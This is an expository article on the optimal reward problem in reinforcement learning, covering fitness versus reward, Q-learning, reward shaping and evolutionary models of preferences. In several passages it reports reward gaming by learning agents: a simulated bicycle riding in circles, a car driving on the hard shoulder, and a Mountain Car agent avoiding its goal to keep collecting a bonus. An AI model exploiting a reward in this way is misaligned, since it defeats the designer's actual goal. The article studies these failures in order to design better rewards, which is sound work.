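# Searching for the best reward function: rewards chosen to maximise a designer's fitness measure across environments

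## Rewards as something a designer chooses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called reward. A designer has to write the function that produces this signal. Usually the designer uses the same measure of success to reward the agent and to grade it later. The optimal reward problem allows the two to differ. The measure used for grading, called fitness, stays fixed, and the designer looks for the reward function that produces the agent with the highest fitness.

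Singh, Lewis and Barto posed the problem in this form in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), as a question about animals and evolution. Singh, Lewis and colleagues stated it more fully in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), which Singh and Lewis supervised at the University of Michigan, recast it for engineers who have one artificial agent to build.

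### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes a small robot that drives around an office picking up empty drink cans. The agent is only the part of the robot's control system that makes the high-level decisions. Everything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including the corridors, the people who leave cans about, and even the robot's own arm and battery.

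At each step the agent receives a state, which is the information it has about its environment at that moment. In the simplest version, the state is just whether the battery is high or low. The agent then picks an action. On a high battery it can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring one. On a low battery it can also go home and recharge. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, such as "search when high, recharge when low". After each action the agent receives a reward, which is always a single number: 1 for every can, −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, and 0 for everything else.

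The whole arrangement is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions open to the agent in each, and fixed probabilities for the next state and reward given the present state and action. "Markov" means that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions made from the present state. For example, a search that starts on a low battery is equally likely to drain it completely however the battery came to be low. The agent normally does not know these probabilities at first and has to learn by acting and observing the results.

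The agent tries to maximise its total reward over the long run. For a robot that never stops working, the plain sum could be infinite, so most algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1). At γ = 0.9, a can collected ten steps from now counts for about 0.39 as much as one collected on the next step. At γ = 0.99 it counts for about 0.91 as much, so the agent gives more weight to later rewards.

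A value function gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards. An action that earns no immediate reward can still lead to a state with high value. Recharging never earns a can, but a full battery lets the agent collect cans later, so a good agent heads for the charger. The agent receives a reward at each step but has to estimate values from experience, and Sutton and Barto regard a method for estimating them efficiently as the most important component of almost every algorithm they cover.

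### Q-learning

Several of the experiments in later sections use an algorithm called Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The entry is its current estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the agent corrects the one entry it has just tried out:

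Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it landed in, and max_b Q(s′, b) is the largest entry for that state over all available actions b. The bracket is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

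Suppose the robot has learned that searching on a high battery is worth 5, while its entry for recharging on a low battery is still 0. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9. The robot recharges, receives a reward of 0, and finds its battery high. The new entry is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 0.45. If the robot does the same again, the entry becomes 0.855, and with more repetitions it approaches 4.5. The entry rises even though recharging earns no reward, because recharging lets the robot search for cans on a high battery.

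The agent usually takes the action with the largest entry for the current state, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random so that it keeps exploring. Watkins outlined a proof that the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. However, convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, so a robot that wears out after ten thousand steps may spend much of that time using a table that is still wrong.

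The reward function appears in this procedure only as the r in the update. As Singh and colleagues observed in 2009, the theory and the algorithms require only that this number be bounded, wherever it comes from. The same code will run with a different reward function, though the new problem may be much easier or much harder to learn.

### Two jobs for one function

Sorg points out that in standard practice, one reward function both evaluates the agent and guides its behaviour through the learning algorithm. A designer can use separate functions for these purposes. Sorg proposes using one function, called the fitness function here, to express the designer's preferences and evaluate the result, and another for the agent to learn from.

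For the can robot, the office manager's measure might be the number of cans collected in a year. The agent could learn from that count alone, or from the count plus a small bonus for entering a corridor it has not visited lately. The manager doesn't care about corridors, so the bonus is a good idea only if it leads the robot to collect more cans. A milder version of this split between the reward an agent learns from and the measure used to judge it is already routine. Sorg notes that designers often train Q-learning agents on discounted reward and then evaluate them on the undiscounted total.

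His main example is chess. A designer wants a program that wins as often as possible, and the obvious reward is a positive number for a win and a negative one for a loss. But this feedback is very sparse, because the agent gets only one informative reward per game and cannot tell from it which move mattered. So it might help to also reward the agent for taking the opponent's queen, even though the designer does not care about queens as such.

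Sutton and Barto give the opposite advice. They think a designer should reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even if it loses the game. In their view, the reward should specify what the designer wants done, and knowledge about how to do it belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial value estimates.

The worry is fair, and keeping the two functions apart does not remove it, but it does give the designer a way to check. If wins remain the measure of success, a reward for winning queens is one candidate among many, and the designer will see that a program that throws away games to win queens has fewer wins. Singh and colleagues, in their 2010 article, accept the textbook's rule as good cautionary advice for a designer who adds subgoals on a hunch. They propose instead to search for the reward and test each candidate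 against fitness.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), a review of where rewards come from in practice, contrasts the rewards used in two well-known game-playing systems. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo used 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. OpenAI's team for the video game Dota used a weighted sum of several signals from the game. Dota experts picked the weights at the start of the project, and the team adjusted them only a handful of times.

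This approach assumes that the designer knows what success is. Sorg gives the example of a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then discovers that it drives on the hard shoulder because nothing penalises that. The fitness measure in this example is incomplete. Sorg sets this problem aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences, so a search for the best reward won't correct for anything the fitness measure leaves out.

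A fitness function assigns one score to the agent's entire history, by whatever rule the designer likes, and does not have to be a running sum. Only the agent's own reward has to arrive as a number at each step. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Researchers still dispute this, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) discusses the disagreement over whether one number can adequately represent several objectives at once.

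### A search wrapped around a learner

Once the designer has separated the two functions, there are two processes to keep track of, one inside the other. The outer process picks a candidate reward function. The inner process starts a fresh agent with an empty table in some environment, say a particular office, and lets it learn under that reward for a whole lifetime. The designer then scores the lifetime by the fitness function, repeats the exercise in other offices, and averages. Then the outer process moves on to another candidate, and in the end it keeps the one with the best average. (The next section gives the formal definition.)

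The reward function stays fixed during an agent's lifetime, and the agent learns nothing from the fitness score. Singh and colleagues hypothesise that the outer search will capture regularities that hold across environments, along with quirks of the agent itself, since the agent is the same in all of them. Learning within a lifetime captures what is specific to one environment. For example, a robot's reward could reflect the fact that batteries run down, which is true in every office, but each robot has to learn where the kitchen is because its location varies.

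It also makes the search expensive, because the price of testing one candidate is at least one complete lifetime of learning.

Engineers have long run a small version of the outer process by hand. Mathewson recounts how a team at Sony AI first trained an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo by rewarding progress around the track. The agent learned to tuck in behind a fast opponent, where it could earn reward without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking. Sutton and Barto describe a project by Reddy and colleagues in which simulated gliders learned to gain height in rising air. After trying several rewards, the team settled on one that combined vertical wind speed and vertical wind acceleration at every step, though they still judged the gliders by altitude. An automated search replaces the engineer's guesses with a procedure, but it needs a goal explicit enough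 to compute. Where such a goal exists, Bailey (2025) writes, the reward can be optimised according to how close the learned behaviour comes to the goal.

### Natural selection as the designer

The 2009 paper came out of cognitive science and modelled the outer search on evolution. Natural selection takes the place of the designer, and fitness is reproductive success. A reward function that copied this fitness measure literally would give 1 at the birth of each child and 0 at all other times. No animal seems to have such a reward function. Animals find food, warmth and sex rewarding, and many also find exploration and play rewarding. Singh and colleagues write that evolved rewards "convert distal pressures on fitness into proximal pressures on immediate behavior". Like the queen in Sorg's chess example, food is something the learner can get feedback on long before the outcome that counts.

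Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, which evolution has made rewarding, from secondary rewards, which become rewarding during an animal's life because they predict primary ones. In reinforcement learning, the reward function corresponds to primary reward and the learned value function to secondary reward. The can robot's attraction to its charger is secondary in this sense.

Clark Hull's drive theory, very influential in the mid-twentieth century, had trouble explaining curiosity. It traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through learned association, so an animal would explore because exploring had led to food before. The 2010 article by Singh and colleagues reviews evidence that fits this account badly. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward.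 Hungry rats will, under certain conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, which leaves little time for the association to form. A secondary reward also weakens unless the primary one keeps following it, but the chance to explore does not weaken in this way.

They therefore treat curiosity as a primary reward, one that evolution built in because exploring animals left more descendants. Rewards of this kind are usually called intrinsic, while rewards like food are called extrinsic. On the evolutionary view, the two kinds differ only in how closely they are tied to reproductive success. Sex is closer to it than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it.

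The analogy with evolution is part of a computational framework and is not intended as a theory of how learning works in real brains. The argument does not require evolution to find the best possible reward function, only that some reward functions confer an advantage over others.

### Why all reward comes from inside

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent and an environment, with a "critic" in the environment that produces the agent's rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto call this seriously misleading as a picture of an animal. Food is in the outside world, but reward signals arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system, and the same meal produces a different signal in a hungry animal than in a full one.

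They redraw the diagram with two environments. The external environment is the world. The internal environment is the rest of the animal's body and brain, including the critic, and the reinforcement learning agent is only the part that learns and decides. If the agent decides to move left, for example, the muscles, which belong to the internal environment, turn that decision into an action. Sutton and Barto's textbook also places the computation of reward inside the body but outside the agent, because the reward defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

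Being "internal" therefore cannot distinguish curiosity from hunger, because both signals come from inside the animal and both depend on its surroundings. Harlow's monkeys, for example, needed a puzzle to be curious about.

For engineers, the other consequence is that, as Sorg puts it, they have to build the whole organism, including the critic. The world rarely contains a ready-made critic that sends the right numbers. Even when a person presses a button marked "good", something in the robot has to interpret the press as a reward, and the designer decides how. Mathewson sees a drawback to putting the reward inside the agent, because researchers can then no longer compare different agents against one shared reward. This is a problem only if they use the same function to train agents and to evaluate them. With a separate fitness function, two robots can learn from quite different rewards and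 the manager can still compare them by counting their cans.

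## The formal problem and what can be proved about it

The two nested processes described above, a search over rewards with a learner inside it, fit into one line. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, with M for an environment, the optimal reward function is

r* = arg max over r in R_A of 𝔼[ F(h) ], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, its memory and settings such as the learning rate. Everything about the agent stays fixed except the reward function r, and A(r) is the agent that learns from r. P gives the probability of each environment M. The angle brackets stand for one lifetime of the agent in M, and h is the resulting history, the complete record of what the agent observed and did. The fitness function F assigns each history a number. The same agent in the same environment can produce different histories, because both involve chance, so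 𝔼 averages fitness over the possible histories and environments. R_A is the reward space, and "arg max" picks the reward function in it with the highest average fitness.

The definition puts few conditions on these parts. The environments must run in discrete steps but need not be Markov. The agent must be able to compute every reward function in the reward space, which is why R carries the subscript A. For example, a robot that keeps no record of where it has been cannot have a bonus for new corridors. The reward space must also contain the fitness-based reward r_F, whose total over a lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. For the can robot, r_F is 1 per can.

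Sorg uses axiomatic decision theory to defend representing F as a single number. Under mild conditions, a designer who can rank all possible histories can assign numbers to them so that better histories get higher numbers.

### The one guarantee

J(r) denotes the expected fitness of an agent trained on r. By definition, J(r*) ≥ J(r) for every r in R_A. The fitness-based reward r_F is in R_A, so J(r*) ≥ J(r_F).

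The proof uses no fact about how the agent learns, so it holds however well or badly the agent learns. Sorg adds that it holds even if the agent discounts its rewards and the designer does not. However, the result is weak because the gain could be zero, and the proof doesn't show where in the space of reward functions to look.

The inequality also concerns true averages, but a search has only an estimate of J(r) for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest estimate can be worse than r_F. Suppose r_F has a true mean of 100, a thousand other candidates all have a true mean of 99, and every estimate has a standard error of 1. With normally distributed errors, the highest estimate among the thousand will be around 102. The search will almost always pick one of the worse rewards and overstate its fitness by about three points.

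Running the winner and r_F again on fresh lifetimes, and keeping r_F if it scores higher, makes a bad pick less likely. It does not restore the guarantee, because the new averages are still estimates. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, did something like this in a planning experiment. They chose rewards on runs of 10,000 steps, then measured them and the fitness-based reward over 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials.

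### Can the reward space contain fitness?

For a lifetime of fixed length, a designer can always write down a fitness-based reward that gives 0 at every step until the last, and then gives F(h). But this reward depends on the whole history. Most searches use a much smaller space of Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state. Some fitness functions have no equivalent reward in that space.

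For example, suppose a robot hangs one lamp in the east room and one in the west room. Each lamp can be red or blue, and the manager wants the two colours to differ. If the state is just the room, a Markov reward consists of four numbers, one for each colour in each room. The totals for the two arrangements the manager likes (red east with blue west, blue east with red west) add up to the sum of all four numbers, and so do the totals for the two she dislikes. Therefore no choice of numbers gives both good arrangements a higher total than either bad one.

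In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories. They proved that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and correctly detect when none does.

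I think this matters less for reward search than it might seem.

A designer who needs only one good robot can reward red in the east room and blue in the west, and the robot will do what the manager wants. This reward misstates the manager's preferences, because she would be just as happy with the colours swapped, but r* only has to produce good behaviour. The limit on what the reward can express matters more if somebody else hangs the first lamp. The right colour then depends on the colour of that lamp, and no reward based only on the room and the robot's own lamp can favour the right colour in every case.

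### Many environments as one

Sorg leaves P out of his definition and writes it for a single environment. The definition is just as general, because a designer can treat a distribution of environments as one larger environment that starts by drawing one of the originals at random according to P, then behaves exactly like it. Every history has the same probability as before, so every reward function has the same expected fitness, and the same r* is optimal.

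Any result proved for one environment therefore also holds for a distribution of environments. The large environment is usually harder for the agent, though, because the agent doesn't see which environment was drawn. Two offices may each be a Markov decision process, but if the kitchen is to the left of the lift in one and to the right in the other, a robot that knows only that it is at the lift can't predict where a left turn will lead, though it might be able to if it also uses its history.

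### When the reward is just the policy

Suppose there is only one office, and the designer knows the best action in every state. She can then give a reward of 1 for the best action and 0 for all others, and an agent that maximises only its next reward will behave perfectly. But this reward function is a copy of the policy, so searching for it amounts to searching for the best policy directly.

This trick fails on a distribution of offices when the reward depends only on the current state, because one table cannot list the way to the kitchen in every building. It works again if the reward can depend on the whole history. By the coin-toss argument, the distribution is one large environment, which has a best action after every possible history. A reward of 1 for that action makes the one-step agent optimal across the whole distribution.

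Sorg accepts this and argues that the optimal reward problem is as general as the problem of choosing an agent outright. He still argues for searching over rewards because they give the search a useful structure. He notes that the set of all functions from histories to numbers is generally too large to search, so in practice the designer has to pick a small reward space. A typical one assigns a few numbers to features, such as hunger, that mean the same thing in every environment, and the agent has to learn the rest.

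### Berries and digging

A small example shows how the best reward depends on the agent and on the distribution. An agent lives for nine days. Each day it can pick berries, which adds 1 to its fitness, or dig, which adds 0. After two days of digging in fertile soil, it can collect a harvest worth 9 the next day, and another harvest requires two more days of digging. Barren soil never yields a harvest.

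A short-sighted agent compares only today's rewards. With the fitness-based reward, it picks berries every day and ends with a fitness of 9, whatever the soil. If the designer gives it a reward of 2 for digging, the result depends on the soil. In fertile soil, it digs for two days, takes the harvest on the third because 9 is more than 2, and completes this cycle three times, for a fitness of 27. In barren soil, it digs for nine days and ends with 0.

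If the soil is fertile with probability p, the digging reward has an expected fitness of 27p, against 9 for the fitness-based reward, so it is better when p is above 1/3. Any digging reward between 1 and 9 has the same effect, so the optimum is not unique. Above 9, the agent would keep digging and ignore the harvest.

A far-sighted agent that knows its soil does not need this help. With the fitness-based reward, it digs and harvests in fertile soil and picks berries in barren soil. With the digging reward, it still harvests in fertile soil, but it digs in barren soil because nine days of digging earn a total reward of 18, while nine days of picking berries earn only 9.

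| Agent and reward | Fitness in fertile soil | Fitness in barren soil | Average at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, fitness-based | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Short-sighted, 2 for digging | 27 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Far-sighted, fitness-based | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Far-sighted, 2 for digging | 27 | 0 | 13.5 |

At even odds, the same change of reward raises one agent's fitness from 9 to 13.5 and lowers the other's from 18 to 13.5. A designer who finds the best reward for a weak agent has to search again after upgrading the agent.

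The average also does not show that half of the short-sighted diggers end up with nothing. A designer who dislikes that risk has to build it into F. If fitness were the square root of the food gathered, picking berries would score 3 and digging would average about 2.6 at even odds, so picking berries would be better.

A larger reward space helps too. The digging reward does badly in barren soil because it keeps rewarding work that has produced nothing. Suppose the designer can make the reward stop once the agent has dug for two days without a harvest. In barren soil the agent now loses two days and picks berries for the other seven. Its average at even odds rises to 17, the most any agent can expect without knowing its soil at the start. This reward beats the fitness-based one whenever p is above 1/10.

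### Six kinds of agent

Sorg and colleagues generalised the contrast between short-sighted and far-sighted agents. They write θ for everything about an agent other than its reward, such as its learning rate, planning depth and algorithm. A designer may have to use a given θ, may be able to choose the best from a limited set that the available computing power allows, or may, in theory, choose from all possible agents. In each case the agent learns either from the fitness-based reward or from the best reward in the reward space. This gives six types of agent, labelled A to F (unrelated to the agent A and the fitness F above).

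| | One given θ | Best θ within limits | Best θ without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward in the space | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in this table adds to the designer's options without removing any, so expected fitness cannot fall. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. B and D have no fixed order, because tuning the algorithm helps more in some problems and tuning the reward helps more in others.

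The gap between B and C is how much the designer loses because of the agent's limits. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments E does strictly better than B, so a better reward recovers part of this gap, which they call mitigation. In the berry example, suppose the designer can use only the short-sighted agent and the two rewards in the table. At even odds, A and B both earn 9, D and E earn 13.5, and C and F earn 18, so the digging reward recovers half of the gap.

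Their other conjecture is that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward. In the 2010 paper this is printed as no difference between E and F, on the grounds that unbounded agents can already maximise the designer's own measure and so need no other. But E is a bounded agent and the reasoning fits C and F, so the printed "E" looks like a slip. Chapter 3 of Sorg's thesis supports this reading. Sorg drops the column for a given θ, reletters the remaining four agents, and states that the two unbounded agents, C and F in the 2010 lettering, perform equally well. E would equal F only if the reward space were rich enough for something like the trick of rewarding each optimal action.

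The thesis also presents the claim as a fact, no longer as a conjecture, and it follows from the definitions. The unlimited set contains every mapping from histories to actions. One of these mappings has the highest fitness (or, if none does, some come as close as one likes to the upper limit), and changing the reward cannot raise fitness beyond that.

An unbounded agent must act as well as possible from its first step, given the probabilities in P. A Q-learning agent with unlimited memory still wastes time at the start of its life filling in its table, so it counts as bounded, as does practically any agent anyone could build. Even so, the result suggests that better rewards should help less as agents improve. Later experiments tested this by varying how far ahead an agent could plan.

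### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Before anyone posed the optimal reward problem, researchers were adding bonuses to rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. These bonuses could lead to unintended behaviour. Sorg recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm, in 1998, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. The agent rode in circles because there was no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong direction.

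Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general cure in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_H, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the agent never stops, and if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^H Φ(s_H) shrinks to zero as H grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. For the bicycle with γ = 1, riding in a full circle back to the same state gives a total bonus of zero.

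If the lifetime ends at a fixed time, the designer also has to set the final potential to zero. Otherwise the agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential.

In the berry example, let Φ be 2 for each day of digging since the last harvest, up to 4, and let γ be 1. The first two days of digging each bring a bonus of 2, so the short-sighted agent digs. In fertile soil, the potential then drops back to 0 at the harvest, so the harvest brings 9 − 4 = 5, which is still the best option. In barren soil, a third day of digging brings no bonus, so the agent turns to berries. Its fitness is 27 in fertile soil and 7 in barren soil, the same as with the reward that stopped after two fruitless days. The far-sighted agent behaves as it did on the fitness-based reward and keeps its average of 18.

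Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that this form is necessary, because no other bonus is safe in every environment. Other bonuses can still be safe in a particular environment. If picking berries is already the best thing to do, an extra 0.1 for picking them does not change the best policy. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that bonuses outside the potential-based form can preserve the best policies in any non-trivial environment. Their method uses the agent's own value estimates and adjusts a bonus only when it would change which action the agent ought to prefer. A bonus can preserve the best policy and still not help an agent find it. When they tested Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare, the three earlier optimality-preserving methods they tried all failed to beat a plain curiosity bonus, and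 theirs did better.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

In 2003 Eric Wiewiora proved that, for many learning agents, adding a potential-based shaping bonus has exactly the same effect on behaviour as simply raising the initial value estimates by Φ(s).

For Q-learning this takes only a few lines. Let Q′ be the table of the agent that receives the bonus. Its update is

Q′(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q′(s, a) + α · [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max_b Q′(s′, b) ]

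Now add Φ(s) to both sides and write Q(s, a) for Q′(s, a) + Φ(s). The −Φ(s) inside the bracket cancels, the γΦ(s′) joins the maximum, and the result is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) ]

This is the ordinary update without any bonus. If the two tables differ by Φ(s) at the start, they always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both agents rank the actions the same way and make the same choices. For such agents, Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to reach a goal into the initial values is therefore equivalent to potential-based shaping.

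The effect of shaping on these agents is therefore temporary, though often large. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, since an agent that starts with the right values has nothing to learn, but a designer would have to solve the problem first to obtain that function.

### Why the best reward may lie outside this class

Shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the best, whichever agent is learning. Reward search guarantees at least as much fitness for one particular agent, which may never get near the best policy. Sorg argues in chapter 6 of his thesis that, for some agents, the best reward is not a shaping reward.

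His argument concerns agents that plan by looking a fixed number of steps, H, ahead. Chess programs do this, and they usually assign a score L(s) to the position s where they stop calculating, as a guess at what would follow. By the same cancellation as before, using L as a potential gives every path the same total as using it as a final score, apart from the constant L(s₀). Both methods therefore rank all plans identically, so shaping can do no more for a planner than a good final score can.

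Suppose two paths have the same start state, the same end state and the same ordinary reward, but pass through different states on the way. A general reward can make one path better than the other, whereas any potential-based bonus leaves them tied.

This proves that general rewards can express more preferences, but not that the extra ones are ever useful. Their usefulness depends on where the planner makes its mistakes. If it calculates every possibility exactly up to step H and errs only by stopping there, the correct final score fully corrects for that, and a general reward adds nothing. Practical planners cannot check every possibility, so they sample. Their estimates are noisy, and when they take the best of several, they tend to overrate it. In the UCT planner, the early simulated paths also contain poor moves that distort the averages. These errors arise at every depth and have little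 connection with a score attached to the last state. A reward that depends on the steps along the way could correct for them. Sorg's experiments with a maze and the board game Othello mostly support this, except at the longest planning horizon in Othello.

### Bonuses for what the agent has learned

A potential on physical states cannot reward an agent for learning something, because an agent that gathers information and returns to where it started is in the same physical state as before. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, address this by using a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state includes both the physical state and the whole history so far. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, which corresponds to P, and updates it with each observation. A complete learning algorithm is then a single policy in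 this larger process, and the best such policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state in this process into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent with only its initial beliefs. The value of information is whatever the history adds to that. In the berry example, where fertile and barren soil are equally likely, an agent that does not know its soil can expect at most 17. If it finds out before the first day, it can expect 27 in fertile soil and 9 in barren soil, or 18 on average. The information is worth 1 on average, although learning that the soil is barren has a value of 9 − 17 = −8.

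On this account, bonuses work by correcting an agent's misjudgement of one of the two values. A novelty bonus compensates for common algorithms ignoring the value of information, and a bonus for being near the goal corrects initial estimates of opportunity that are too low. Bonuses fail when they track these values badly. For example, an agent rewarded for observations it cannot predict may keep watching a television that changes channels at random, because it cannot predict the next picture even though none is useful.

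The potential-based form carries over to the larger process. If φ(h) is a potential on histories, the bonus is γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}), and the same cancellation applies. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm in every such process if and only if it has this form. The theorem applies to meta-learning, in which an outer process trains a learning algorithm and only the outer process receives the bonus.

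They tested it on a choice between two levers, one paying out with probability 0.1 and the other with 0.9, over ten pulls. The potential was the number of pulls of whichever lever had paid out first. With this bonus, the outer process learned faster and still found the best strategy. When they used the same count directly as a reward, the agents stuck with the first lever that paid out, even when it was the 0.1 lever.

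For an ordinary agent that receives the bonus itself, the potential must also be bounded and never decrease during training. One such potential is the number of different levers tried so far. With 100 levers, it can rise at most 100 times, after which it can no longer favour one policy over another. Lidayan and colleagues prove that, for any such potential, the best policy under the shaped reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy under the real reward.

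They also trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When rewarded directly for distance from the bottom, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using distance as an ordinary potential stopped this, but the agent learned no better than without a bonus. Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far as a potential on histories helped the agent reach the goal sooner.

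These theorems describe the policy that would be best under the shaped reward, but a bounded agent may die or run out of computation before it finds that policy. For such an agent, the reward with the highest fitness can be one that changes the best policy. If the berry picker's reward must be a fixed number for each act and can't depend on past digging, the designer can get the berry picker to the harvest only by rewarding digging in barren soil too.

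## Models from economics and psychology of evolved preferences

Economists have studied the same problem by asking which utility function would have led a person to leave the most descendants. A utility function gives each outcome or act a number and so determines what the person chooses. Natural selection again takes the place of the designer, and utility that of the reward. The agents in these models mostly act on beliefs they already hold, which can be wrong, rather than learning by trial and error.

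### Why people want more than descendants

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why people care about anything other than descendants if only descendants count in evolution. They model an agent that makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as a meal that is risky to obtain. The agent succeeds, meaning it lives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next. The agent sees a noisy signal of each and forms the estimates p̂ and q̂.

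The agent gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and an extra b from the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore accepts when

p̂ + b > q̂

Fitness is just the probability of success, so b = 0 gives the fitness-based reward. If the agent interprets its signals correctly, b = 0 is best, and any taste for the act itself could only lead it astray. In general, the best b satisfies

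𝔼[ p − q | p̂ − q̂ = −b ] = 0

The left side is the true advantage of accepting, averaged over the occasions on which an agent with bonus b is exactly undecided. If that average is positive, the agent should be accepting on those occasions, and a larger b would make it do so. (This assumes that the true advantage never falls, on average, as the estimated advantage rises.)

In one of their examples, q is always 1/3. The agent sees p exactly, but its signal about q is pure noise. Both p and this signal are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent takes both at face value. Without a bonus (b = 0), p averages 1/2 when the agent is undecided. This is more than 1/3, so the agent rejects too often. With a bonus b, that average becomes (1 − b)/2, which equals 1/3 when b = 1/3.

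That bonus raises the probability of success from 0.5 to about 0.525. An agent that knew q would reach 0.556, so the taste for accepting closes four-ninths of the gap. This is mitigation as described in the previous section, though here the agent's limitation is a false belief.

The result depends on a restriction that Samuelson and Swinkels call crucial: the agent must use one rule to turn every signal into an estimate. Otherwise evolution could correct the belief instead of relying on b. They defend the restriction with the case of carrots. If people differ slightly in how much they like carrots, selection will favour whichever taste works best, and nobody has to know about vitamin A. Evolving a brain with built-in knowledge of nutrition would take trial and error in a vastly larger space, and no individual lives long enough to learn which nutrients lead to healthy births. A better single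 rule would not remove the need for b either. In the example, some rules make b = 0 best for one value of q, but none does so for every value.

### Steaks, snakes and mushrooms

An act's b is different from its value. People who enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it need no separate taste for courtship, however valuable courtship is. Errors also matter only when the agent is undecided, so an agent can overrate an option on average and still do better with a push towards it. The push has to be strong where the agent's information is nearly worthless. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can hold off for only a few seconds, presumably because they rarely have a good reason to.

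The best bonus for the same food can also differ between situations. In another of their examples, rejecting succeeds half the time, and accepting succeeds 9/16 of the time on average, whether the agent has a steak in front of it or would have to hunt for one. The chance that accepting succeeds varies less for the steak at hand, so the agent's doubts about eating it carry less information. The best bonus is 3/8 for the steak at hand and 1/8 for the hunt. A single fixed taste for steak can't match both, but a taste of 1/8 plus a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten produces the best bonus in each situation.

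The penalty is a form of temptation. An agent with it may avoid steakhouses even when it is certain to order the salad, because seeing a steak it doesn't eat is unpleasant. An uneaten steak has no effect on fitness, but the designer can use its presence to decide how far to trust the agent's judgement.

Samuelson and Swinkels also use this reasoning to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose one crossing in a thousand of a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite, and the other 999 pass without any sign of a snake. A poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly per attempt, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will almost certainly get sick and stop eating it. A person who makes the same mistake about the swamp gets no warning, and after a thousand crossings has about a 63% chance of having died. A fear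 that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful against snakes than against mushrooms.

This argument goes beyond their formal model, which has one decision and no learning. It is close to the reinforcement learning version of the problem, because the innate reward covers what the agent can't safely learn. They credit Arthur Robson with a related argument from 2001 that an agent valuing only descendants would have too few births to learn from.

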